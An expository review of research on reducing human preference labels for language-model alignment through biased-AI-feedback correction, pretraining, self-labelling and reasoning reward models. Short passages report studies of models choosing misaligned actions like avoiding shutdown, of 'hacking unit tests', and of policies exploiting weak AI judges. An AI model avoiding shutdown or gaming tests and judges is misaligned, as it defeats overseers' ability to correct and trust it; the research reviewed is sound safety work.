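In practice the developer doesn't know the bias and has to estimate it from pairs that both people and the model have labelled. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) use such pairs to correct DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. An AI judge labels a large set of pairs and a smaller set that already has trusted labels. On the smaller set, they calculate how much the training loss changes when AI labels replace the trusted ones. They then subtract that change from the loss on the large set, after adjusting for differences between the responses in the two sets.

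The test used 14,764 summarisation prompts. With trusted labels for 10% of them, the corrected method had a win rate of 73.4%. Plain mixing reached 67.9% with the same labels and needed trusted labels for 30% of the prompts to reach 72.5%. Under a second judge that had played no part in the labelling, the corrected method with 10% trusted labels and plain mixing with 30% had almost equal win rates (72.5% and 72.9%). So correcting for bias reduced the number of trusted labels needed by about two-thirds.

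No people took part in that test. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels, and the researchers deliberately biased the AI judge towards longer summaries, so it agreed with Haiku only 63% of the time. A correction has more to fix when the bias is that large. The win rate was 76.3% with the correction and trusted labels for 30% of prompts, still clearly below the 81.6% reached with trusted labels for every prompt.

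Cheap and expensive labels can also work well together without an explicit correction. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to answer questions with two possible answers. They assumed, in an invented currency, that unreliable labels from a much smaller model cost $0.10 each and correct labels cost $1 each. They trained Llama on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

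Buying only cheap labels was best with $65 or less, and buying only correct ones was best with $4,097. Between those budgets, a mix was best. At $257, the best mix was 90% cheap labels and gave 77% accuracy. If the developer spends the whole budget, that means about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, with roughly half the money spent on each. At $1,025, the best mix was 30% cheap labels, which accounted for about 4% of the spending.

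Mallen and Belrose's explanation is that cheap labels improve the model at first but soon add little. Money is then better spent on correct labels. Training on the correct labels last also corrects some of the earlier mistakes.

Banerjee and colleagues trained on human and synthetic data in a single run, and they tested mixtures only at $13,000, where human data already did well on its own. Mallen and Belrose's results suggest trying a mixture at a budget too small for human data alone to do well. With $1,000, for example, a developer could train first on $100 of synthetic conversations and then on about 690 human pairs.

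Other differences between the two studies make mixing look better in Mallen and Belrose's. Their expensive labels are correct by construction, while human preference labels are noisy. Their cheap and expensive labels also come from the same pool of questions. And a classifier only picks an answer, so it can't learn clashing writing styles from two sources of text.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

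A human label is most useful where the AI label is wrong. Suppose a model labels 100,000 pairs, 80% of them correctly, and a developer can afford 5,000 human labels, all of them accurate. On randomly chosen pairs, people would correct about 1,000 AI labels. If the developer can find pairs that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, people would correct 3,000. If people label a separate dataset, as in Banerjee's mixtures, they correct none. Results from mixing are therefore weak evidence about whether targeted labelling would work.

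*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find GPT-4o's labeling errors. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train the reward model on those labels. They then compare the reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair. If GPT-4o's choice scores far higher, the label is probably right, because it fits the general pattern of the other labels. A small or negative gap suggests a difficult pair or a mistake.

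The researchers reverse the AI labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model's predictions and have people relabel the next most doubtful ones. They then train a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeat the process. They include each human label four times in the training data and leave out many of the doubtful AI labels.

People labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 7% in OpenAI's summarisation dataset. The table shows how often a Claude judge preferred the final model to one trained only on demonstrations.

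| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The gain also depended on repeating the targeted human labels and filtering out doubtful AI labels. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, Xu and colleagues kept the targeted labels but dropped both steps. After five rounds, the reward model's accuracy on dialogue had risen only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when both steps were used. Without them, the much larger number of AI labels could outweigh even well-chosen human labels. The researchers describe no repetition or filtering for the randomly chosen labels, so the table probably overstates the benefit of targeting by itself.

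The "human" labels in this experiment were also unusually clean. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels. They then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction (25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summarisation labels) and treated the result as the truth. Their targeted labels therefore drew indirectly on human judgements of all the pairs, including the 93% or 94% that were not targeted. The cleaning also removed many of the cases that a reward model finds hard to learn, which are the cases the method sends to people. Real annotators would make more mistakes on those pairs, and the method would repeat each mistake four times.

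Mallen and Belrose gained much less from targeting. They bought correct labels for the questions their model was least certain about. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error, and at larger budgets it made no difference.

The saving Xu and colleagues report also looks smaller in dollars than in percentages. The dialogue dataset has 161,000 pairs, so 6% of it is about 9,700 human labels. At Banerjee's price of $1.30 per label, those would cost about $12,600, nearly as much as the $13,000 tier of human data in that study.

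## How far can pretraining stand in for human labels?

Pretraining can replace many human labels, though seldom all of them. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments on summarising Reddit posts, making the reward model about 1.5 times as large made up for halving the number of labels. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a reward model on labels that the pretrained model had produced itself. The chat assistant trained with this reward model scored as well on average as one trained with human labels. The approach fails when people want something that couldn't be inferred from the model's pretraining text.

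A pretrained model has processed a vast amount of text in which people praise, correct and insult one another, so it already distinguishes polite answers from rude ones and true claims from false ones. Labels are needed only to identify which of these distinctions the developer cares about. Suppose the model distinguishes 1,000 qualities that a developer might plausibly want. Picking one out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, since 2^10 is 1,024, so ten perfect and well-chosen labels could be enough. Real labels are noisy, and many pairs of answers don't help tell the candidate qualities apart, so the true number is larger, though still far smaller than the number needed to teach the quality from scratch.

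A formula in Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, makes this more exact. Take a rule that gives an answer to every question, and let P be the probability of that rule under the pretrained model. Picking out the rule takes −log₂ P bits. With N labels, its accuracy on new questions may fall short of its accuracy on the labelled ones by up to

√((−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

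where δ is the accepted risk of a larger shortfall. With a risk of 5% and a shortfall of ten percentage points, a rule that takes 10 bits needs about 1,300 labels, and one that takes 1,000 bits needs about 100,000. Worst-case formulas like this usually exaggerate the number of labels. The useful part is the proportion: labels grow roughly in line with bits, and better pretraining lowers the number of bits for the rules people actually follow.

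### Bigger models, fewer labels

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%, so doubling the model's size helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. A team that gave up half its comparisons could recover the lost accuracy with a model about 1.5 times as large (2^(1.1/1.8)).

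That trade saves money only up to a point. Cutting 64,000 labels to 32,000 saves about $21,000 at Lee's price of $0.67 per label, but a larger reward model makes policy optimisation more expensive. Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model and the policy the same size, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days. Making both models 1.5 times as large would add roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, or $7,000 at a rental price of $1.75 an hour. Halving the labels again would save about $11,000 on labels but add about the same in compute. These sums cover a single run and leave out the cost of pretraining the larger model.

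In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's greater size didn't make up for its lack of training on human demonstrations and rankings. It could probably have produced many of the better answers, but a helpful answer is only one of many plausible continuations of a prompt.

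People preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt contained a few examples of following instructions. Some of the benefit of the human labels therefore came just from indicating the task, which examples in a prompt can also do.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how size substitutes for data on a task that involves no human feedback, predicting Python code. They trained some models on Python alone and others on English text first. They then worked out how much additional Python a model without the English would have needed to do equally well, and called this the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

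D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. The exponent on size is about twice the exponent on data, so a model ten times as large is worth about 100 times as much Python. Halving the data calls for a model about 1.4 times as large, close to the 1.5 implied by the summarisation results. The agreement may be luck, since one experiment measured accuracy at predicting people's choices and the other measured how well a model predicts code.

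Pretraining helps less as the amount of data for the target task grows. In one example, pretraining a small model on English text had the same effect as multiplying its 300,000 characters of Python by about 1,000 (the fitted formula gives about 475). With ten times as much Python, the formula's multiplier is between six and seven times smaller. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they were pretrained on English than if they were trained on Python from the start. Replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages improved transfer to Python, especially when there was very little Python.

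*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The part of the loss that more data can remove is

(A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β)

where p is the amount of pretraining data and f the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves G, the "transfer gap". Even with unlimited pretraining, this part of the loss can't fall below G × f^(−β) unless the developer gets more fine-tuning data. This is the same sort of wall as in the invented formula for labels and compute. The form comes from earlier work and has no settled theory behind it, so another formula might predict the results better.

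### Changing what the model learns from

A developer can also put preferences into the pretraining data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for reward models using votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They built 15 million pairs by taking two answers to the same question with different net votes and treating the higher-voted one as preferred. They then fine-tuned the reward models on ordinary preference datasets of three sizes.

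The table shows how accurately the 72-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' responses. The scores include a correction for length and formatting.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | Without Stack Exchange votes | With Stack Exchange votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

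With pretraining on the votes, 7,000 labels did better than 100,000 without it, but not as well as 800,000. The three datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how many labels the pretraining replaces. The 7,000 labels came from trained annotators under strict quality control, which may be why the 100,000-label dataset, 14 times as large, adds so little.

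The votes are also human judgements, but Wang's team did not have to pay anyone to cast them because people had already done so for other reasons. The method saves money on labels but uses about 2,000 times as many human judgements as the smallest fine-tuning dataset contains.

More votes steadily improved the reward models' ability to spot deliberate errors. In the largest model, they also improved its ability to tell correct from incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. On subjective preferences, more votes didn't help at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the reward models put less weight on length and formatting as training went on, while many of the test labels favoured long, elaborate answers. Correcting for style revealed an advantage for the largest model. But more votes still brought no improvement, and the correction made little difference on the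 expert labels, so style can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps votes on technical answers contain little information about what other people like in a chatbot.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added model-written text to the pretraining data instead. They tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on scenarios that offered a safe action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained on text that was about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. These documents covered situations like those in the test questions, with thousands of documents for each question. But the effect was about as large on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

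All the models were then trained further on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without the extra documents still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on them. The later training was at a disadvantage because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the documents covered deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues also didn't vary the number of labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels the documents would replace.

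Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. A developer who is already pretraining a model would need only about 200 more hours to add 1% more text, plus the cost of generating the documents. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so the method is practical for a team that starts from an existing model.

### Labels from the model's own consistency

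In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for true-or-false labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. Unlike the AI labels in the previous section, these come from a model with no training beyond pretraining, so they don't rely on human feedback from earlier training.

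The search tries to maximise the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where D is the set of claims with their labels. P(D) measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, take each claim in turn, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and find the probability the model gives to the label on the claim left out. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. The constant α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

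The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label four claims as true or false. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4, so requiring exactly one true claim in each pair leaves four possibilities. Two of them mix the concepts, for example by treating honesty as harmless and correct code as harmful, so the labels on one pair make those on the other harder to predict. The other two are consistent, but one treats both honesty and correct code as harmful, which conflicts with how the model understands "harmless". The remaining labelling, false, true, false, true, gets the best score.

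Wen and colleagues give no probabilities for this example. Invented ones show why the method needs more than the score:

| Labels on claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others (invented) | Contradictions | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

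The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Labelling everything true is a very predictable pattern, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to rule it out. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search begins with about eight randomly labelled claims and adds or changes one label at a time. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score. If U(D) rises, the new labels stay. If it falls by an amount d, they stay with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and declines. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance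 of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. This technique, called simulated annealing, lets the search escape from poor early guesses.

### What self-labelling costs

The appendix to Wen's paper reports that ICM needs an average of 2.0 steps per label on preference pairs and 3.9 on maths solutions, measured on sets of 128 examples. Each step can take many model calls because it has to recalculate the probability of every label already in the set, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The total number of calls therefore grows with the square of the number of examples. At two steps per label, 128 examples take roughly 16,000 calls and 256 take about 66,000.

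Shrivastava and colleagues took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H200 processors. Assuming the run lasted four hours and each processor cost $3 per hour, each label cost about $0.19. This is less than a third of Lee's estimate for a human label but about 170 times what Raghavendra and colleagues paid for an AI label. ICM is therefore expensive compared with using an existing judge, but it has the advantage of working without one.

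For Claude, Wen's team used a version that needs less compute. It divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one group, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group. This avoids recalculating every label after each change and lets the work run in parallel.

### How good are the labels?

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task. The tasks were choosing the better of two responses (Alpaca), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K).

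| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | Source of comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | One human annotator per pair |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | Correct answers |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | Correct answers |

Of the three, only Alpaca tests a substitute for human preference labels. Its test answers came from a majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person. A model that has learned a widely shared idea of helpfulness may agree with the majority more often than a single annotator does. The result shows ICM can beat one noisy label per pair, which is easier than beating careful annotation.

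In a more demanding test, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. A second assistant used a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

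The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants. Anthropic very probably trained that model partly on human feedback, so human judgements may have influenced the evaluation even though one assistant was trained without them. If anything, this should favour the assistant trained on human labels. But a reward model can miss faults that a person would notice, and the paper reports no human comparison of the two assistants. An earlier version of the paper from Anthropic has the same limitation. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's production reward model as the judge, and an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of its contests against a human-supervised one.

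Scores for the reward models themselves give a better estimate of how many human labels self-labelling can replace. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, training on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Claude Haiku and 6% for Claude Sonnet. Against 5,000 human labels, self-labelling was slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. So for Sonnet, the stronger model, 5,000 self-labels were as useful as somewhere between 512 and 5,000 human labels.

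The better pretrained model gained more from human labels, which seems odd. The difference came largely from two hard test sets, on which most of the reward models did little better than guessing. Sonnet reached 66% on them with 5,000 human labels. A stronger model may be better both at guessing what careful labels would be and at learning from them, so scale doesn't necessarily make human labels less valuable.

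### Simpler methods and larger datasets

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether ICM's elaborate search is necessary. In one alternative, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, those labels go into the next prompt as a guide, and the process repeats. This labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. For Alpaca and GSM8K, they also came close to the results from correct labels by asking the model for labels directly, removing contradictions and fine-tuning on the rest. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labelled example scored within one percentage point of prompting with several correctly labelled ones, because the model mostly learned from the example what kind of answer to give.

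An attempt to reproduce ICM's results with the published code failed. On Alpaca, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. A developer without human labels to check against wouldn't have known when to stop the search.

ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA may come partly from the correct labels that the method was supposed to do without. The consistency rule used information about which answers to a question shared the same correct label, so if the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could determine the labels of the others too.

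The size of the dataset affects the exchange rate even more. Alpaca and GSM8K have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen's team used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on the full datasets, the labels provided with the data improved accuracy by about ten percentage points. Their unsupervised methods mostly produced no improvement, and accuracy with some of them fell to between 50% and 55%. They didn't test ICM at that size. Still, parity at 2,000 labels seems a poor predictor of parity at 20,000, because a model's own labels can stop adding new information while external labels continue to add it.

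### Preferences the model can't guess

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they assumed that the user always preferred that poem. The only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The model surely had the concept of the sun and could have checked each poem for the word, but it had no information that this user cared about it. This result fits the theory of Qiu and colleagues, who argue that the supervision in methods like ICM is already present in the pretrained model, so the methods work when the model's prior is close to the process that produced the right answers. An arbitrary taste for sunny poems is improbable under that prior, and more searching can't make it probable. One sentence from the user or a modest number of labels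 would solve the problem, but either would have to come from a person.

Failures can be harder to see when the model finds a sensible pattern that isn't the one people want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with bootstrapping and several methods that read a model's internal activations. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it has similar accuracy and needs much less compute.

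The first challenge was a distracting feature that stood out more than the truth. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. Nearly all the methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about whether the statements were true.

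The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. Canavan's team tested how well methods could rank sequences of computer commands by how malicious they were, after training on sets in which 99% or 100% were safe. The score was how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 50%. No method that learned from these sets scored above 75%. A method that instead learned from correct labels on a much easier task scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. So easily obtained labels from another task can help, if the model is capable enough to generalize from them.

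For the last challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political claims that have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but all the methods without labels for the task were about as confident on both. This is a problem for value learning, where many questions have no agreed answer. They also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, since a developer with no correct labels has nothing to check the results against.

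People also disagree about values in ways that a single idea of "helpful" can't capture. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the views of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party. They put the inferred answers into a prompt as examples and tested whether a model could predict the group's other views. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's examples did about as well as real survey answers, scoring 71.7% against 71.2% on international opinion questions and 81.9% against 81.0% on American ones. Results were also close when the model chose responses for different types of user (78.7% against 79.2%) or wrote answers to political questions (4.29 against 4.44 out of 5).

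The labels' consistency with one another seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. When Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the inferred answers, keeping the same share correct but making them less consistent, accuracy on the opinion questions fell by about eight percentage points. Smaller models were less reliable. On the international questions, only the largest Llama fully matched the survey answers, and the examples made a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model worse on three of the four tests.

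The averages also hide countries where ICM didn't help. It brought no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues then took the three countries with the lowest accuracy, supplied real answers to the four questions where ICM was least certain for each, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. Those four labels still required answers from many people, because each was the most common answer in a national survey.

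Adding the real answers made the full set of labels less coherent but more accurate. The search had found a set of opinions for Nigeria that was coherent but wrong. If the pretraining text contains little about what Nigerians think, a larger model trained on the same text has no more information about their opinions, and a longer search will only make the guess more coherent. These methods still need answers from Nigerians, though pretraining can help the model learn more from each one.

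## Does longer judging by a model save human labels?

In mathematics, longer judging has replaced many human labels. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning and was trained on 8,000 human labels beat one that gave immediate verdicts and was trained on 712,000. The evidence that longer judging saves labels of human preferences is much weaker. Most studies keep the training labels fixed and measure how accuracy changes with more compute, and it usually rises by only a few percentage points.

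### From a number to a written judgement

An ordinary reward model reads a text and outputs only a number. The length of the text determines how much compute the model uses, and running it again produces the same number. A generative reward model writes an assessment in words, and the score comes from that assessment. It can use more compute by writing a longer assessment, or by writing several and combining their scores. The assessments differ because the model picks each word partly at random.

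Suppose a prompt and two responses total 600 tokens and each assessment takes 500. An ordinary reward model processes 600 tokens. A generative reward model that writes 32 assessments processes at least 16,600, about 28 times as many, without further human labels.

### DeepSeek's reward model

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind at the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, the model first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that question. It then uses them to criticise each response and score it from 1 to 10.

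How much principles help depends on their quality. On a set of difficult chat questions, Google's Gemma 2 27B picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. With principles that had already led GPT-4o to correct verdicts, it reached 68.0%. The team therefore trained the model in two stages to write better principles.

In the first stage, an older DeepSeek model judged each labelled example three times. The researchers threw out judgements that contradicted the label, along with examples that the DeepSeek model got right every time. Gemma learned to imitate the rest. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. A judgement earned +1 if it gave the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The labels came from human preferences, AI feedback and maths answers that a program could check.

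The model can use more compute by judging the same responses several times, in shuffled order, and adding up the scores. If response A gets 7, 8 and 6 while response B gets 7, 6 and 7, A wins by 21 to 20. A second reward model can also predict whether each written judgement is correct, so that only the half rated most likely to be correct is counted.

The table compares this model with a single-number reward model that Liu's team trained from the same base on nearly the same preference data. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

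| Method of judging | Average of four test sets | Crowd preferences | Questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 68.6 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| One written judgement, no randomness | 69.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| One written judgement, sampled at random | 67.9 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| 8 votes | 70.6 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| 32 votes | 71.0 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| 8 votes, filtered | 72.0 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| 32 votes, filtered | 72.8 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

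Liu and colleagues compare voting with a single random sample and find that 32 votes gain 3.1 points. A developer who wanted only one judgement would turn the randomness off, and 32 votes gain 1.1 points over that judgement. The filter adds another 1.8 points, but it also learned from labelled examples, so that part of the gain doesn't come from compute alone.

The single-number model predicted crowd preferences better than 32 filtered votes did. Its average score was lower mainly because it judged harmlessness poorly. It correctly picked the most harmless of several responses 34% of the time, compared with 58% for filtered votes.

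The team also compared adding votes with using a larger model. On RewardBench, one of the four test sets, 32 plain votes from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, about the same as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.4%). Eight filtered votes from the smaller model scored 89.8%. The larger model was at a disadvantage because it received no reinforcement learning and learned from only 50,000 sampled judgements.

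The smaller model used more compute to match the larger one. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model activates only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model take about 23 times as many operations as one judgement of the same length from the larger model. But the smaller model needs far less memory and can write all 32 judgements in parallel.

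Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length but had no special training as a reward model, scored 84.9% on a sample of 300 RewardBench examples, below the 86.0% that the 27-billion-parameter model reached with one judgement. R1 did best of all on the reasoning questions, at 95.6%, but badly on safety.

### What voting can and can't correct

Majority voting means sampling several verdicts and keeping the most common one. Self-consistency applies this to reasoning by having a model work through a question several times and counting only its final answers. Both work well when errors are random, but when a model is more likely to be wrong than right about a question, taking more votes makes a wrong verdict more likely.

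Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability 0.8 on the 80% of pairs that are easy and 0.3 on the 20% that are hard, perhaps because it is biased toward long answers and the better answer in the hard pairs is short. One sample is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the time. The majority of three samples is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 on an easy pair and 0.216 on a hard pair.

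| Votes (invented example) | Easy pairs correct | Hard pairs correct | All pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 80.4% |
| 33 | over 99.9% | 1% | 80.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 votes, then falls back to 80% with more votes as the judge stops getting hard pairs right by luck. Higher accuracy requires information the judge doesn't have, such as a human label.

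DeepSeek's results on questions with a correct answer are similar. Going from one sample to 32 votes raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Giving the model the correct answer to compare with raised accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6%.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used votes to produce training labels, as Banerjee's team did with 32 votes per pair. The labels were for training process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each of about 64,000 maths solutions 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. The researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing these labels. Their marks matched a single check on 76% of steps and the majority verdict on 89%.

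If each check had the same 76% chance of being right on every step, the majority of 16 votes would be right about 99% of the time. The gap between that figure and the observed accuracy suggests that the checker was systematically wrong on around a tenth of the steps, although some of the disagreements may be the researchers' mistakes.

Voting still improved the trained model. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a maths solution, and its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The trained model's score rose from 63.9 with single checks to 67.5 with votes. Labels from a checker that could see the right answer gave only 66.4, because the checker tended to approve bad steps when the final answer was right. So extra compute replaced answer keys in this experiment. Rahman and colleagues did not train the same model on human step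 labels, so their results don't show how much human work the extra compute could replace.

Agreement among votes can also be used to decide where to spend compute. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a reward model makes five parallel attempts and reasons at length only when their consistency falls below 0.8. This handles random error efficiently but can miss systematic error. If four matching verdicts out of five count as consistent, the invented judge would skip the long reasoning on 56% of the hard pairs and be wrong on nearly all of those.

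### Later reasoning reward models

Several later systems train the judge's reasoning with reinforcement learning, treating the preference label as the right answer. *IRPM* (2026) lists RM-R1, RRM and J1 among them and tries to reduce the compute they need. Many such judges compare responses in pairs, which takes a lot of compute when a policy produces a group of responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements, while scoring them individually takes 16. *IRPM* therefore uses pairwise labels to train a model that scores one response at a time.

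A model has to learn to judge at length, and this can take compute before reward-model training begins. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a human-annotated dataset and uses it to train both single-number and generative reward models. The generative method failed when it started from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but worked with a 49-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to reason.

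Reasoning also seems to make a judge harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges with and without reasoning, then scored the policies with a separate "gold-standard" judge. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges kept scoring higher with those judges while their gold-standard scores began to fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges reached very high gold-standard scores. But the gold-standard judge was also a model, so people might not have rated those policies as highly.

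None of these results shows how many human labels the extra reasoning saves, since measuring that requires varying the number of labels too. *Reason Only When Needed* trains on fixed preference datasets, as does *Think Twice* (2025), whose reward model reconsiders its first assessment in a second turn.

Liu and colleagues came a little closer to testing this when they retrained their model without its maths preference data. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 86.0% to 83.0%, a drop slightly larger than the 2.5-point gain from 32 votes. But the maths labels came from checking answers by rule, so they required no human judgement.

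### An exchange rate from mathematics

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, varied both the number of labels and how the model judged. They used PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of maths solutions as right or wrong. Starting from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they trained one verifier to classify each step immediately. Its largest training set had 98,000 solutions and 712,000 labelled steps.

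The other verifier, ThinkPRM, started from the same model but learned to write out its checks. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote its training examples, and the researchers kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These covered about 8,000 steps.

ThinkPRM, which writes out its reasoning, used 8,000 labels. It did better on ProcessBench than the verifier that used 89 times as many labels (712,000) without written reasoning.

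That rate is too high in one respect, because it includes only the labels on examples the researchers kept, and they also needed labels to reject the others. When they later applied the same procedure to the whole dataset, it produced 65,000 usable examples. At that yield, 1,000 examples would use about one sixty-fifth of the labels, or 11,000, and the rate would fall to roughly 65.

Factors other than longer judging also helped ThinkPRM. It was trained on text written by a larger model, which the other verifier was not. Its base model could also check solutions without any of these labels, scoring 73 and 68 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Training on the 1,000 examples raised those scores to 87 and 86. Some of that improvement came from teaching the model to finish its outputs properly. The share of unusable outputs, many of which came from the model getting stuck in loops, fell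 from 13% and 19% to 2%.

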